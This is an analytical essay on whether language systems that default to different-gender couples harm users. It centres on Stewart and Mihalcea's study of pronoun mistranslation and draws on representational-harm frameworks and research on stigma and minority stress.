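# Heteronormative Defaults in Language Technology: Whether Systems That Recognise Only Different-Gender Couples Do Harm

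## Heteronormativity, representational harm and system defaults

On 1 November 2023, Google Translate rendered the Spanish sentence "la abogada besó a su esposa" in English as "the lawyer kissed his wife". "Abogada" is the feminine form of the word for lawyer, so the Spanish describes a woman kissing her wife, but the translation makes the lawyer a man. Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) give this example on the first page of *Whose wife is it anyway?*, a study of such errors.

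Spanish and English show gender on different words in this sentence. Spanish nouns are grammatically masculine or feminine, and articles and adjectives change to match. For most nouns this has nothing to do with people ("la mesa", a table, is feminine), but a noun that names a person usually follows that person's gender. The possessive "su" can mean either "his" or "her". In English, "lawyer" can refer to anyone, and the possessive shows the lawyer's gender. A correct translation therefore has to use the gender of the Spanish noun to choose the English pronoun, which Google Translate failed to do. Stewart and Mihalcea suspect that the system favours fluency over faithfulness. "His wife" is a more likely phrase in English than "her wife", and a system that relies heavily on likelihood can produce it even where the source rules it out. This explanation is a guess based on the outputs of a commercial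 service, though a reasonable one.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the computational study of human language, have reported related behaviour in other systems. Some language models fail to recognise romance between two men, and some chatbots write almost only about a man and a woman when a user asks for a love story. Some researchers call these outputs harmful because they present the different-gender couple as the norm, even though they contain no insults and withhold nothing from anyone. These researchers take their main terms from queer theory, linguistics and earlier work on fairness in machine learning.

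### Heteronormativity and hostility

Heteronormativity is the assumption that heterosexual relationships are the normal case and others are exceptions. The poet Adrienne Rich described it before the word was current. In *Compulsory Heterosexuality and Lesbian Existence*, Rich (1980) discussed four recent books that reviewers had welcomed as feminist and complained that none of their writers asked whether women would choose men, other things being equal. She thought Jean Baker Miller's *Toward a New Psychology of Women* was written as though lesbians did not exist. Writers felt obliged to explain why a woman might love women but never why she might love men, and Rich found it remarkable that so large an assumption had "glided so silently into the foundations of our thought".

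Rich herself went much further, arguing that heterosexuality is a political institution that men's power imposes on women by means ranging from physical enslavement to disguising the alternatives. A mistranslated pronoun belongs at the mild end of that range because it disguises same-gender relationships.

The literary scholar Michael Warner did much to popularise the word "heteronormativity". In *Fear of a Queer Planet*, Warner (1991) used it to criticise social theorists whose accounts of whole societies left out sexuality or considered only heterosexuality. Warner argues that much of heterosexual privilege lies in "heterosexual culture's exclusive ability to interpret itself as society". For example, a society that leaves the care of old people to their spouses and children will put lesbians and gay men at greater risk of neglect, even if nobody dislikes them. This was close to how things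 stood in 1991, when no country let two women or two men marry.

Warner added that heteronormativity persists "even when coupled with a toleration of minority sexualities", which distinguishes it from hostility. A person can wish gay people well and still ask every new male colleague about his wife. Similarly, a translation system can, without any intent, translate a sentence about a lawyer's wife so that the lawyer becomes a man. Stewart and Mihalcea claim that the bias is systematic and needs correcting, not that it is malicious or intentional.

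A system can also treat gay people's ordinary speech as offensive even if it handles the lawyer and her wife correctly. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on LGBTQ people and language technology, reports that text classifiers regularly label words such as "gay" and "queer" as toxic when the writer used them neutrally or warmly. Conversely, a filter for abusive language would not flag "the lawyer kissed his wife".

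A test for hostility can easily miss heteronormative defaults, and researchers have run far more tests for hostility. *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research* (Hobbs, 2025) reviewed 55 papers that measure bias related to sexuality. The most common technique, used in 16 of them, was comparing scores from an automatic detector of toxic or hateful language. Two papers measured translation accuracy and one dealt with detecting heteronormativity. Hobbs also found that 38 of the 55 never clearly defined sexuality, and that some used methods that themselves treated heterosexuality as the default.

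This does not make heteronormativity less harmful by definition. Warner thought that the pressure to be normal did violence of its own. The definition does not establish whether a pronoun in a translation adds to that pressure.

### Allocative and representational harm

Early work on fairness in machine learning mostly concerned decisions about who gets a loan, a job interview or a flat. In 2017 Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished allocative harm from representational harm, and many later papers have adopted the distinction. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives their definition of allocative harm, which arises when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups. Representational harm concerns how a system portrays a group, including whether it misdescribes the group or leaves it out. A bank's model does allocative harm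 if it denies loans to same-gender couples who could repay them. If a translation system does harm by changing a same-gender marriage into a different-gender one, that harm is representational.

Representational harm can overlap with the unfair distribution of services. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) includes services among the things that a system can distribute unfairly, and translation is a service. If it works well for one set of couples and badly for another, the second set gets less for the same money. The same paper uses a separate term, "capability fairness", for equal (or justifiably different) performance across groups, on the grounds that gaps in performance are easier to measure than their consequences and may well lead to them. Misreading a couple can therefore count as a gap in product quality as well as a failure of portrayal, though most of the argument in the literature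 concerns portrayal.

Researchers who want a finer division of representational harms often use the scheme in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which deals with image tagging, the automatic labelling of what a picture shows. The scheme has circulated in two versions. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, credit Katzman and colleagues with five kinds of representational harm. The version published in 2023 lists four and treats the fifth, denying people the ability to self-identify, as a separate harm to individuals that can give rise to the others.

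| Kind of harm | What happens | Example from image tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | A system imposes an identity on people without their consent or involvement | Software sorts people into men and women by their looks |
| Reifying | A system treats the boundaries of a social group as natural and fixed | The same software presupposes that there are two genders and that a face shows which |
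| Stereotyping | A system repeats an over-generalised belief that keeps a group in its place | A tagger labels female doctors "nurse" |
| Erasing | A system fails to recognise a group, or the things and activities bound up with its identity | A tagger has labels for Christian objects and none for a menorah |
| Demeaning | A system casts a group as less worthy of respect | A tagger labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" |

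Erasing is the closest fit for the lawyer and her wife, because the source text describes a couple of two women and the translation does not. Katzman and colleagues also describe a subtler form, in which the tags are accurate but omit what is significant, as when a photograph of suffragists marching is tagged "people", "walking" and "street". A summary that kept both men in a story but left out their marriage would be the equivalent in language. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a broader catalogue, lists this subtler form separately and calls it alienating.

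Denied self-identification also fits, but only when real people are describing themselves. The lawyer in the test sentence is not a real person, so the system has no self-description to override. But if a real lawyer translates a short third-person biography she wrote of herself and reads that she lives with "his wife", the system has replaced her account of who she is. Katzman and colleagues emphasise this difference between one person and a group. In their scheme, the other four harms affect the standing of a whole group, and denials of self-identification cause those harms when they form a pattern. A single bad translation can wrong the woman who wrote the biography, but the claim that same-gender couples in general are harmed needs evidence that the error recurs.

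The error is arguably stereotyping as well. Image systems have labelled female snowboarders as men, as if riding a snowboard were evidence of being male, and a translator that writes "his" next to "wife" treats having a wife as the same kind of evidence. In their bias statement, the paragraph that sets out what they count as bias, whom it harms and why, Stewart and Mihalcea object that the error reinforces the stereotype that relationships between people of different genders should be the norm. Demeaning is the poorest fit, since the output does not belittle anyone, at least on its face.

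Classifying an output under one of these headings does not prove that it caused harm. Katzman and colleagues define representational harm as a contribution to harmful social hierarchies, which treat some groups as inferior and keep them in subordinate positions. Someone who says that "his wife" erases same-gender couples still has to show, or at least argue, that such erasure helps keep those couples subordinate.

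### Marked and unmarked couples

Linguists call a category marked when speakers add a label to it and unmarked when they leave the label off. Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, gives the example of weddings. People say "gay wedding" but hardly ever "straight wedding", because "wedding" on its own already suggests a man and a woman. People presume the unmarked version is more common, and it also has higher social standing.

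Grammar has the same asymmetry. Traditional Spanish usage treats the masculine as the general form, so a group of male and female lawyers is "los abogados", while "las abogadas" refers only to women.

Researchers were discussing markedness in algorithms before they turned to chatbots. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reproduces a list of representational harms by Crawford, who drew the 2017 distinction with three co-authors. The list includes "ex-nomination", which means setting up a group as the norm by giving it no name of its own, as when people say "politician" for a man and "female politician" for a woman. Gillespie cites Safiya Noble's work on search engines, where the query "professional hairstyles" brought up only pictures of white people. To see pictures of Black people, the user had to add the word "black" to the query.

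The unmarked category is thus a natural candidate for a system's default, which is what the system produces when the input leaves something open or when the system ignores what the input specifies. A program trained on a large amount of human writing learns from text in which "wedding" mostly means a wedding between a man and a woman.

Marking a group with a label can harm or help, depending on the circumstances. Katzman and colleagues point out that going unmarked can protect people, since a label makes it easier for a hostile employer or an attacker to find them. In other circumstances, a label brings recognition that a group has long lacked. They add that labelling a privileged group that usually goes unmarked can draw attention to its privilege.

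### Settled and open inputs

This definition of a default covers two situations that call for different evidence. In "la abogada besó a su esposa", the input settles the couple's genders, and a system that translates "su" as "his" has overridden it. In the other situation, the input leaves the genders open and the system has to choose them. For example, Gillespie asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft for a short story in which "two people meet, fall in love, and live happily ever after". A story about a man and a woman is a good answer to that prompt, and so is a story about two men.

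A tester can mark each output right or wrong when the input is settled. Stewart and Mihalcea count a translation as correct if the English possessive matches the gender of the Spanish noun. An open input has no single correct output, and one story proves nothing, so Gillespie put each prompt to each tool fifty times. Such a test yields a proportion, and somebody then has to decide what proportion would have been acceptable. The base rate, meaning how common same-gender couples are in a given population, is clearly relevant to that decision. It is much less relevant in the translation case, because the sentence is about a same-gender couple, however rare such couples may be.

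The remedies also differ. Translation systems tend to turn the English "the doctor" into the masculine "el doctor", and Stewart and Mihalcea note that Google responded by showing translations for the different genders side by side. That suits a sentence that leaves the gender open, but in "the lawyer and her wife" the word "her" identifies the lawyer as a woman, so one of the two translations would be wrong.

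The same default to different-gender couples may well cause both kinds of output. It is not visible when the input is "el abogado besó a su esposa", about a male lawyer, because it supplies the correct pronoun. The system would get a perfect score on a test made up only of such sentences.

Some inputs are ambiguous. Stewart and Mihalcea left the French word for "analyst" out of their tests because "l'analyste" has the same form for a man and a woman, so the sentence doesn't show which pronoun is correct. They also acknowledge that some women use the masculine "el abogado", so they claim a bias only about grammatical gender, not about gender as people live it. Even in the opening example, "su esposa" could in principle mean the wife of another man mentioned earlier, though the sentence alone gives a reader no reason to think so.

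Gender is even harder to infer from names. One of Gillespie's stories paired Alex, a software engineer, with Lena, a graphic designer, and the only pronoun it used was "they". Gillespie classified it as "presumably straight" but acknowledged that Alex could be a woman.

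## The argument that recognising only different-gender couples harms users

Stewart and Mihalcea make their case for harm in a six-sentence bias statement just below the abstract. They define consistent mistranslation of the pronoun as a form of bias against same-gender relationships, then say whom it harms and why. They rely on a series of linked premises and allege at least three different harms, some much easier to support than others.

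### Why papers carry bias statements

The practice of explaining why a system's behaviour is harmful grew out of a complaint by Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in NLP systems to see what each considered wrong with the behaviour it measured. About 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% showed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on system performance instead. Researchers used "racial bias" for unpleasant word associations, uneven sentiment scores and toxicity detectors that penalise African-American English, although these can hurt different people for different reasons. Blodgett and colleagues argued that calling a behaviour biased is already a judgement, so researchers should say which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

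The organisers of the Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP adopted this advice for their 2020 meeting. They asked every author for a bias statement and assigned each paper a reviewer from the humanities or social sciences to comment on it. *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021) sets out their guidance. Its bad example says that biased word representations can lead to biased systems and contribute to social injustice. One of its good examples says that toxicity detectors harm speakers of African-American English by stigmatising the dialect, perhaps driving its speakers out of online discussion, and leaving them to deal with the detectors' mistakes. Stewart and Mihalcea published their study at the same workshop in 2024.

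Hardmeier and colleagues want authors to state their moral assumptions so that others can dispute them and judge whether a proposed fix would work. They do not ask for proof that the harm has happened, so a bias statement can meet their standard and still be factually wrong.

### The premises

Set out in order, Stewart and Mihalcea's argument is roughly this:

1. Translation systems consistently get the pronoun wrong in sentences about same-gender couples.
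2. These errors present the different-gender couple as the norm.
3. Nothing about a person's gender makes a consensual relationship less valid.
4. People in same-gender relationships already face stigma in many societies.
5. The systems therefore impose a norm on their users that harms them.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim. Amazon's service, the most accurate of the three that Stewart and Mihalcea tested, chose the right pronoun in 51% of the same-gender sentences and 100% of the different-gender ones. The bias statement's description of systems that "only recognize certain types of relationships" is too strong, since Amazon's recognised same-gender couples about half the time. The argument still works with the weaker claim that the systems are far more reliable for different-gender couples, but the norm is then harder to see. A user who sees five of ten sentences about two wives translated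 correctly might reasonably conclude that the product is faulty and think no further about it.

Premise 2 can mean that a system treats the different-gender couple as its default, or that its errors reinforce a stereotype about what relationships *should* be like. The direction of the errors establishes the first for Amazon's service, which turned same-gender couples into different-gender couples about half the time and never did the reverse. No single output could establish it, because "the lawyer kissed his wife" is an ordinary sentence. Stewart and Mihalcea also make the second claim, but that is a causal claim about people, and the direction of the errors does not establish it. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, criticise this step across the literature, where researchers show that a system's outputs match an existing inequality and leave it implicit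 that the outputs make the inequality worse.

Premise 3 is the moral premise, and it covers only consensual relationships. Stewart and Mihalcea say that a tester need not treat every relationship as valid, for instance when a difference in age or power may be a sign of abuse. Some people reject premise 3 on religious grounds, but they still have no reason to accept a translation with the wrong pronoun. A translator who disapproves of divorce still has to translate "ex-wife" accurately. When the input makes the couple's genders clear, accuracy is reason enough to want the right pronoun. Premise 3 matters more when the input doesn't specify their genders, as in a request for a love story, because there is no source text to follow. Someone could then defend a system that wrote only about different-gender couples by saying that other couples do not deserve an equal place.

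Premise 4 holds that this error should worry anyone more than other errors of the same size because it adds to a history of contempt for same-gender couples. If a translation system kept turning violists into violinists, the violists could fairly complain about the quality of the service, but the error would not add to any such history.

The conclusion follows from the four premises only with the further assumption that a stigmatised group ends up worse off when a system treats its members as exceptions. This assumption is plausible, but Stewart and Mihalcea do not argue for it, and the evidence needed to support it would depend on who is supposed to be worse off.

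### Users, readers and the standing of the group

One group that may be harmed is users whose own relationships the system gets wrong, such as the lawyer who translates her biography and finds "his wife" in it. Stewart and Mihalcea mean such users when they mention people "for whom their relationship is especially important". To show that these users are harmed, a researcher would need to know how often people translate texts about their own relationships, how often the result is wrong, and how they feel when they notice. Artificial test sentences can help estimate only the error rate.

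Methods from psychology can help measure how users feel about such errors. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on errors in photo search, such as software wrongly finding an oven in a picture of a woman. They distinguished experiential harm, meaning that people report feeling bad, from pragmatic harm, a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. In one experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found various errors on a scale from 0 to 9. On average, they rated errors that fitted a gender stereotype 0.62 points more harmful than neutral ones. The difference came from the women, who rated the stereotypical errors 1.06 points more harmful. The men's difference of 0.18 points was indistinguishable from zero. Researchers could ask people in same-gender and different-gender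 couples to rate mistranslated sentences in the same way.

Their answers would still need interpreting. In a later experiment with 300 people, Wang and colleagues found that participants, especially men, minded more when the software put lipstick or other feminine items on a man than on a woman. The researchers suggest that the men may have felt their masculinity was threatened, or that the reaction reflects hostility to transgender people, and they argue that designers should give such reactions less weight. Translation would raise the same problem, since a straight man might be more upset than the lawyer was if the software called his partner his husband. Anyone who thinks her complaint should count for more needs a reason other than the amount of distress, and premises 3 and 4 are the obvious candidates.

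Readers who pick up the norm from translated text might also be harmed. Unlike the harm to the lawyer, this harm does not depend on anyone noticing the mistranslation. A reader who knows no Spanish cannot tell that the lawyer was a woman. They feel no distress, but they encounter one fewer same-gender couple. Evidence of harm would be a change in what such readers believe or do. For example, they might underestimate how common same-gender couples are, or become quicker to assume that a new colleague's spouse is of a different gender.

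Wang and colleagues tested for changes of this kind with gender stereotypes. They randomly assigned 600 people to search results with stereotypical errors, the opposite errors or neutral ones, then measured their beliefs and attitudes and had them tag and caption photographs. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences. They suspect that the effects are too slow and diffuse to show up in a short experiment, and they recommend long-term observational studies. Earlier work on image search had found very small effects on people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. These results don't rule out an effect on readers of translations, who may see the same error for years. However, the claim that an error "reinforces the stereotype" is still a hypothesis, and the most closely related experiment did not support it.

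The harm might also fall on same-gender couples as a group, by lowering their standing in society or keeping it low. To show this, researchers would need to find the error across many services, languages and kinds of text that people actually read, and then connect such omissions to how employers, officials or neighbours treat the group. Stewart and Mihalcea say that mistranslation may "disenfranchise" people, which suggests a loss of this sort, but they do not explain how it would happen. Hardmeier and colleagues use the same word for dialect speakers online, and Blodgett and colleagues explain how it can happen in that case, since a biased toxicity detector can get people's posts removed. A mistranslated pronoun doesn't remove what people write, but it could make it harder for a couple to speak for themselves in a language they don't know, for example in a letter to a landlord.

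A study of outputs alone could not settle whether recognising only different-gender couples harms users. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) make that point about reduced participation in public life, which they think researchers should measure by following people's behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

### The home-loan example

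Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, extend the argument to allocative harm. They asked language models to identify the relationship between two speakers in film dialogue, and found that the models were less likely to predict a romantic relationship when both names suggested the same gender. They then describe a hypothetical advertising system that uses social media interactions to identify married couples and promote low-interest home loans to them. If the system's model could not identify same-gender marriages, those couples would not see the offer.

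The example is hypothetical. Sancheti and colleagues did not test an advertising system or name a lender that finds customers this way. For the harm to occur, the lender would have to guess at marriages from people's posts, the model would have to miss same-gender spouses in those posts, and the couples would have to have no other way of hearing about the loan. The second condition is more doubtful than the experiment might suggest. For the tests of gender pairings, they set aside dialogues with explicit clues such as "sir" or "father", so the model had to rely largely on names. Social media posts may include such clues, as when a man writes "my husband".

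Blodgett and colleagues found that this kind of extension was common. In 16% of the papers they surveyed, researchers named an immediate representational harm alongside a more distant allocative one, usually an imagined effect of stereotypes on CV screening. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Sancheti and colleagues rely less on their loan example than some of those researchers did on theirs, because they also argue that the models' errors would make LGBTQ people less visible, and that argument does not depend on the example.

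A system that fails to recognise a couple can also protect their privacy. Sancheti and colleagues point out that people are often careful about revealing a romantic relationship, and they want any such predictions kept confidential unless the people concerned consent. A model that recognised every same-gender marriage would solve the loan problem, but an advertisement addressed to "you and your husband" could out a man to anyone who saw his screen.

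Chien and Danks give the example of an algorithm that labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant has lost nothing material, yet may suffer a representational harm if the label is wrong and leads them to think less of themselves.

### Whether a depiction can harm without an effect

Suppose that a system mistranslates the lawyer's biography and nobody ever opens the file. Accounts of representational harm disagree about whether this harms anyone.

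Chien and Danks would have to say that an unopened file does no harm, because it changes nobody's mind. They criticise most definitions of representational harm as "behaviorist", meaning that the definitions point to observable conduct such as derogatory language or discrimination. In their own account, the harm consists of changes in thoughts and feelings that may hurt someone, and conduct is only a sign of it. They list psychological questionnaires that researchers could adapt to measure stress, social anxiety or a sense of belonging to a group. Their definition is wider because it covers a woman who reads "his wife" and thinks a little less of her marriage, even if she never mentions it. Chien and Danks also think that a negative depiction can be permissible. For example, a model that associates less education with lower creditworthiness may describe the economy correctly and help a government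 direct support where people need it.

Corvi and colleagues analyse a system's output using speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of what people do by saying things. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters words, makes a request by uttering them and may get the salt as a result. Corvi and colleagues likewise separate a system's output from its effects on the world, and they count harm as one of those effects, which agrees with Chien and Danks. However, the effect that matters most to Corvi and colleagues is the "entrenchment" of a harmful social hierarchy, and they hold that this occurs at the moment the system generates the output. Changes in people's beliefs and feelings can come then or later.

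On that view, the unopened biography could do harm. Researchers can then find harm just by examining outputs, which makes their work easier, but they cannot check the effect separately from the output that supposedly caused it. If an output can affect society without being read, its effect is hard to distinguish from no effect. This problem rarely arises with a popular service, because somebody will read most of what it produces. But in that case the reading presumably does the damage, and a sceptic can ask for evidence that it does.

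The account also fits translation less well than one might expect. Corvi and colleagues define erasure as language that disempowers a group by making a social hierarchy look simpler, or its members more alike, than they are. Their example is a flat denial that bisexuality is real. "The lawyer kissed his wife" contains no denial, and a person checking the English output would see the erasure only by comparing it with the Spanish. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework deals with particular outputs, not differences in performance between groups, and would need some adapting to cover those differences.

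Blodgett and colleagues tell researchers to treat representational harms as "harmful in their own right", by which they mean that such a harm counts even when nobody loses a job or a loan. Their reason is that language helps to keep some groups below others. They describe how the view of African-American English as bad English goes along with penalties for its speakers in schools, in housing and in court. This is an argument from consequences, although the consequences are spread across a whole society, and it does not show that the depiction in a translation hurts anyone if nobody reads it.

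The lawyer may have a better complaint if she says that the company wronged her. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) takes the distinction between harms and wrongs from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to someone's interests and a wrong is unjust treatment. In one of the paper's examples, a company's hiring algorithm rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group. She disliked the company and has happily taken a job elsewhere, so the rejection wronged her without harming her. The same would be true of a married couple who was unjustly passed over by the imagined loan promotion but did not want to borrow.

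In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) applies a similar idea to fake images. The central case is a pornographic deepfake that nobody except its maker can learn about. Kirkpatrick thinks making it is still wrong, because people have an interest in deciding what others do with their likeness, but concedes that some readers will not share this intuition. One could similarly argue that the lawyer has authority over how she describes herself, and that a system that rewrites her as a man overrides that authority even if nobody opens the file.

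The analogy is loose. Kirkpatrick is concerned with people who take someone's biometric features without consent, and exempts artistic depiction. The lawyer supplied her own text and asked for a translation, so she is more like a client whose interpreter has misquoted her, which is a real but smaller grievance.

Diberardino and colleagues note that an earthquake can harm people but cannot wrong them, whereas a builder who puts up an unsafe house can do both. Translation software also cannot wrong anyone, so the complaint has to be against the company that offers it. Stewart and Mihalcea do not claim that anyone acted with malice or intent, and they ask readers not to use the study to blame individuals, since engineers rarely know of every error their systems can cause. The complaint is then something like negligence, and it is stronger against a company that has learned of the error and left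 it in place.

The lawyer's complaint about her own biography can therefore be justified without a measured effect, but the claims about readers and about the standing of same-gender couples need one because they are claims about effects on people.

### The bias statement judged by the workshop's guidance

Stewart and Mihalcea do well by the standard of Hardmeier and colleagues. They identify a specific behaviour, say whom it affects most and state a moral premise that many of the papers in Blodgett and colleagues' survey would have left out. They also keep bias and harm separate, defining the bias in one sentence and arguing in the others that it is harmful. In *Some Myths About Bias*, a critique from queer studies, Calado (2025) complains that researchers often equate bias with harm and so lose the differences between denigrating, stereotyping and underrepresenting a group. Calado's own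 two-sentence bias statement lists these categories without saying whom they hurt.

Stewart and Mihalcea are weaker on how the behaviour does harm. They use strong phrases, "disenfranchise" and "impose a normative bias", without explaining how either happens. Blodgett and colleagues also recommend that researchers draw on the experience of the people a system affects, but Stewart and Mihalcea's evidence consists of machine translations of artificial sentences, with no reports from people in same-gender relationships.

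Hardmeier and colleagues ask authors to consider what their definition of bias might overlook, and Stewart and Mihalcea do so at the end of their paper. Because they restrict their test to grammatical gender, it counts a woman who goes by the masculine "el abogado" and her boyfriend as a same-gender couple. Premise 1 is therefore about nouns, while premises 3 and 4 are about people. The argument can move from nouns to people as long as the gender of the noun usually matches that of the person, which is a fair assumption for "la abogada" and slightly riskier for "el abogado".

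They also note that not all LGBTQ people are in same-gender relationships. A bisexual woman with a husband would get the right pronoun from all three services nearly every time, so the test would miss any harm that heteronormativity does to her.

Finally, the study covers only masculine and feminine forms, not the gender-neutral language that some speakers of Spanish, French and Italian use. Stewart and Mihalcea acknowledge this omission and call for work on it. A translation system could get every sentence in the study's test right and still be unable to translate one about a lawyer and her non-binary spouse. The workshop's guidance includes a model sentence stating that systems which treat gender as binary are harmful because they erase or exclude non-binary and transgender people.

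## Research on stigma and reports from queer users

Stewart and Mihalcea assume that members of a stigmatised group are worse off when a system treats them as exceptions. Since the 1960s, sociologists and psychologists have studied whether being treated as an exception harms people, mostly by looking at how people treat one another. Their theories suggest several ways a wrong pronoun could hurt someone, and some reasons to doubt that it would hurt much.

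### Theories of stigma

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman studied encounters between people with a discrediting attribute and people without it. He called those with the attribute "discredited" if others can see it or already know of it, and "discreditable" if others don't know yet. Discredited people have to cope with how others react, while discreditable people have to manage information by deciding whom to tell, how and when. A lesbian on the phone to a stranger is usually discreditable. If she has written in her biography that she has a wife, she has decided to disclose it, and a translation that turns her into a man reverses that decision without her consent.

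Critics later complained that researchers defined stigma too vaguely and concentrated on individuals. The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan responded in 2001 with a definition that puts more weight on society. *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* describes how people pick out a human difference and label it. The dominant culture links the label to undesirable traits, and people use it to separate "us" from "them". Labelled people then lose status and face discrimination, so they do worse in life. This process depends on power, because a group without power can dislike another group but can't exclude it from much.

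The translation "The lawyer kissed his wife" fits Link and Phelan's definition of stigma poorly. Their definition starts with a label, but the translation removes the same-gender couple without labelling it. At most, the error might help to keep an already stigmatised group's status low. A company whose software translates for millions of people has some power over which couples they read about, but there is no way to work out from the definition how much that matters.

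The psychologist Gregory Herek used the term "sexual prejudice" for heterosexual people's negative attitudes towards homosexual behaviour, gay and bisexual people, and their communities. *Contesting Sexual Prejudice to Support Sexual Minorities*, a study of Chinese social workers, notes that such prejudice can appear in institutions as well as individuals. Translation software has no attitudes, so only institutional prejudice could apply to it. Herek's broader account of sexual stigma is more useful here because it includes the assumption that everyone is heterosexual unless they say otherwise. Warner pointed out that this assumption can persist without any hostility.

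Ilan Meyer's 2003 model of minority stress makes the most direct prediction of harm to individuals. According to *Sexual Minority Status, Anxiety–Depression, and Academic Outcomes*, a study of Italian students, Meyer thought this stress was distinctive in three ways: it adds to the strains that everybody has, it is chronic because the social arrangements behind it are stable, and it originates in society rather than in the person. Meyer identified four stressors, which *Network Analysis of the Association between Minority Stress and Activism*, a Polish study, lists from the most external to the most internal: prejudice events, the expectation of rejection, concealment and internalised homophobia.

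A woman who reads "his wife" in her own biography might experience it as a very mild prejudice event. If this keeps happening, she may come to expect that forms, strangers and programs will get her marriage wrong, and may stop mentioning it. The event doesn't have to be hostile. *Health disparities in one of the world’s most progressive countries*, a review of research on the Netherlands, names heteronormativity alongside prejudice and stigma as a source of minority stress. But most of these stressors depend on what a person notices, so the minority stress model gives little reason to expect stress in a woman who never learns of the mistranslation.

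The Dutch review also discusses structural stigma, an idea associated chiefly with the psychologist Mark Hatzenbuehler. The term covers policies, social conditions and cultural norms that "constrain opportunities, resources, well-being, and health of the stigmatized". Researchers often study it by comparing places with different laws and attitudes. For example, the review cites a study in which Pachankis and colleagues used a European survey of 123,428 men who have sex with men, which covered their mental health and whether they concealed their orientation. A default in a translation service could arguably count as a cultural norm, but the service makes the same mistake in Stockholm as in Warsaw, so comparing countries could not isolate the default's effect.

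Stewart and Mihalcea cite none of these theorists in the body of their paper. Their bias statement mentions stigma without a reference. For the claim that stereotypes about LGBTQ people's relationships may damage their self-image, they cite a 2021 study by Park and colleagues of how Wikipedia portrays LGBT people. An analysis of articles can show that a portrayal is negative, but not how it affects readers' self-image. At most, Park and colleagues could report evidence that others had collected. Meyer's model would have been a better choice, since internalised homophobia is a form of damaged self-image.

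### Stigma and couples

Research on couples comes closer to the claim because it deals with disapproval of a relationship as well as of the people in it. In one online survey, 480 adults in the United States who were in interracial or same-gender relationships reported how much stigma their relationship faced from family, friends and the public. Stigma from friends was most clearly associated with problems. People who reported more of it also reported less commitment, trust and love and poorer communication about sex, and had higher odds of being victims of a partner's aggression. These associations remained after the researchers controlled for discrimination the participants had faced as individuals. Egalitarian attitudes and coping with stress as a couple seemed to weaken some of them.

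The survey suggests that contempt for a couple may do harm of its own, but it could not establish causation. Friends may disapprove of a relationship because one partner is aggressive, and unhappy people may notice more disapproval. The survey also covered three sources of stigma and eleven outcomes, so a few of the associations could be due to chance. Even taken at face value, the result is a weak guide to the effects of software, because friends' disapproval mattered most and a translation service is more like the public than like a friend.

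*Relationship stigma negatively impacts the relationship quality of trans women* reports larger differences in a smaller group, 89 trans women in San Francisco. For those who often felt they had to hide their partnership, the odds of being satisfied with its intimacy and closeness were about 7% of the odds for the others (95% confidence interval 1% to 68%), so the true difference could be very large or fairly modest. Many trans women have male partners, so this was not a study of same-gender couples. The result suggests that hiding a relationship is bad for it, or that people hide relationships they are unhappy in. It would apply to a translation error only if the error led someone to hide their relationship more.

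In one experiment, psychologists randomly assigned African Americans in romantic relationships to read about continuing discrimination against either African Americans or the Inuit. Reading about their own group led people in shorter relationships to rate their relationship lower. So a text can affect how people see their own relationship, at least briefly. But this text was plainly about open discrimination, which is a much stronger reminder of stigma than a stray "his".

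Heteronormativity has had less of this kind of testing. *Behavior without beliefs*, a study of university students in Chile, describes empirical tests of it as fairly recent and warns that the available measures may leave out relevant parts of it. For *Heteronormativity in the Lives of Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, and Queer Young People*, Pollitt, Mernitz and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 people aged 18 to 24 about how they made sense of heteronormativity in their own lives. The participants put biological parenthood above other ways of having a family but rarely brought up marriage. This is a small reason not to assume that the norm affects young people most through the word "wife". The interviews can show how some participants think about the norm, but they can't measure how much harm it does.

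Reczek's *Sexual- and Gender-Minority Families*, a review of research from 2010 to 2020, found that most studies dealt with people's relationships with the families they grew up in, their intimate relationships, and the families in which they were parents. It also found that researchers had concentrated on gay, lesbian and same-gender families and neglected others, including those of asexual and non-binary people. The couples in the translation tests are thus the kind psychologists know most about.

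### When strangers presume that a partner is of a different gender

The closest human parallel to the translation error is a stranger's wrong guess about somebody's partner. Sociologists have recorded such guesses as they happened and studied them with conversation analysis, which uses detailed transcripts of ordinary talk.

*Heteronormativity in action* (Kitzinger, 2005) examines 59 after-hours calls to a doctor. Callers and doctors used words for family members as though a family consisted of a married man and woman living with their own dependent children, and nobody in the calls treated this as a problem. Kitzinger argues that a social problem can exist even when no one in the conversation is aware of any trouble. A critic of translation software has to make the same argument about readers who never notice the error. The calls show how people reproduce the norm, but Kitzinger infers its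 role in the oppression of gay people "by extrapolation".

Heterosexual callers benefit from the norm without effort. Kitzinger's *Speaking as a heterosexual* (2005) describes how people regularly reveal that they are heterosexual while doing something else, for example by mentioning a husband or an in-law. When a woman asks a doctor to help her sick husband, neither of them hears it as an announcement about her sexuality.

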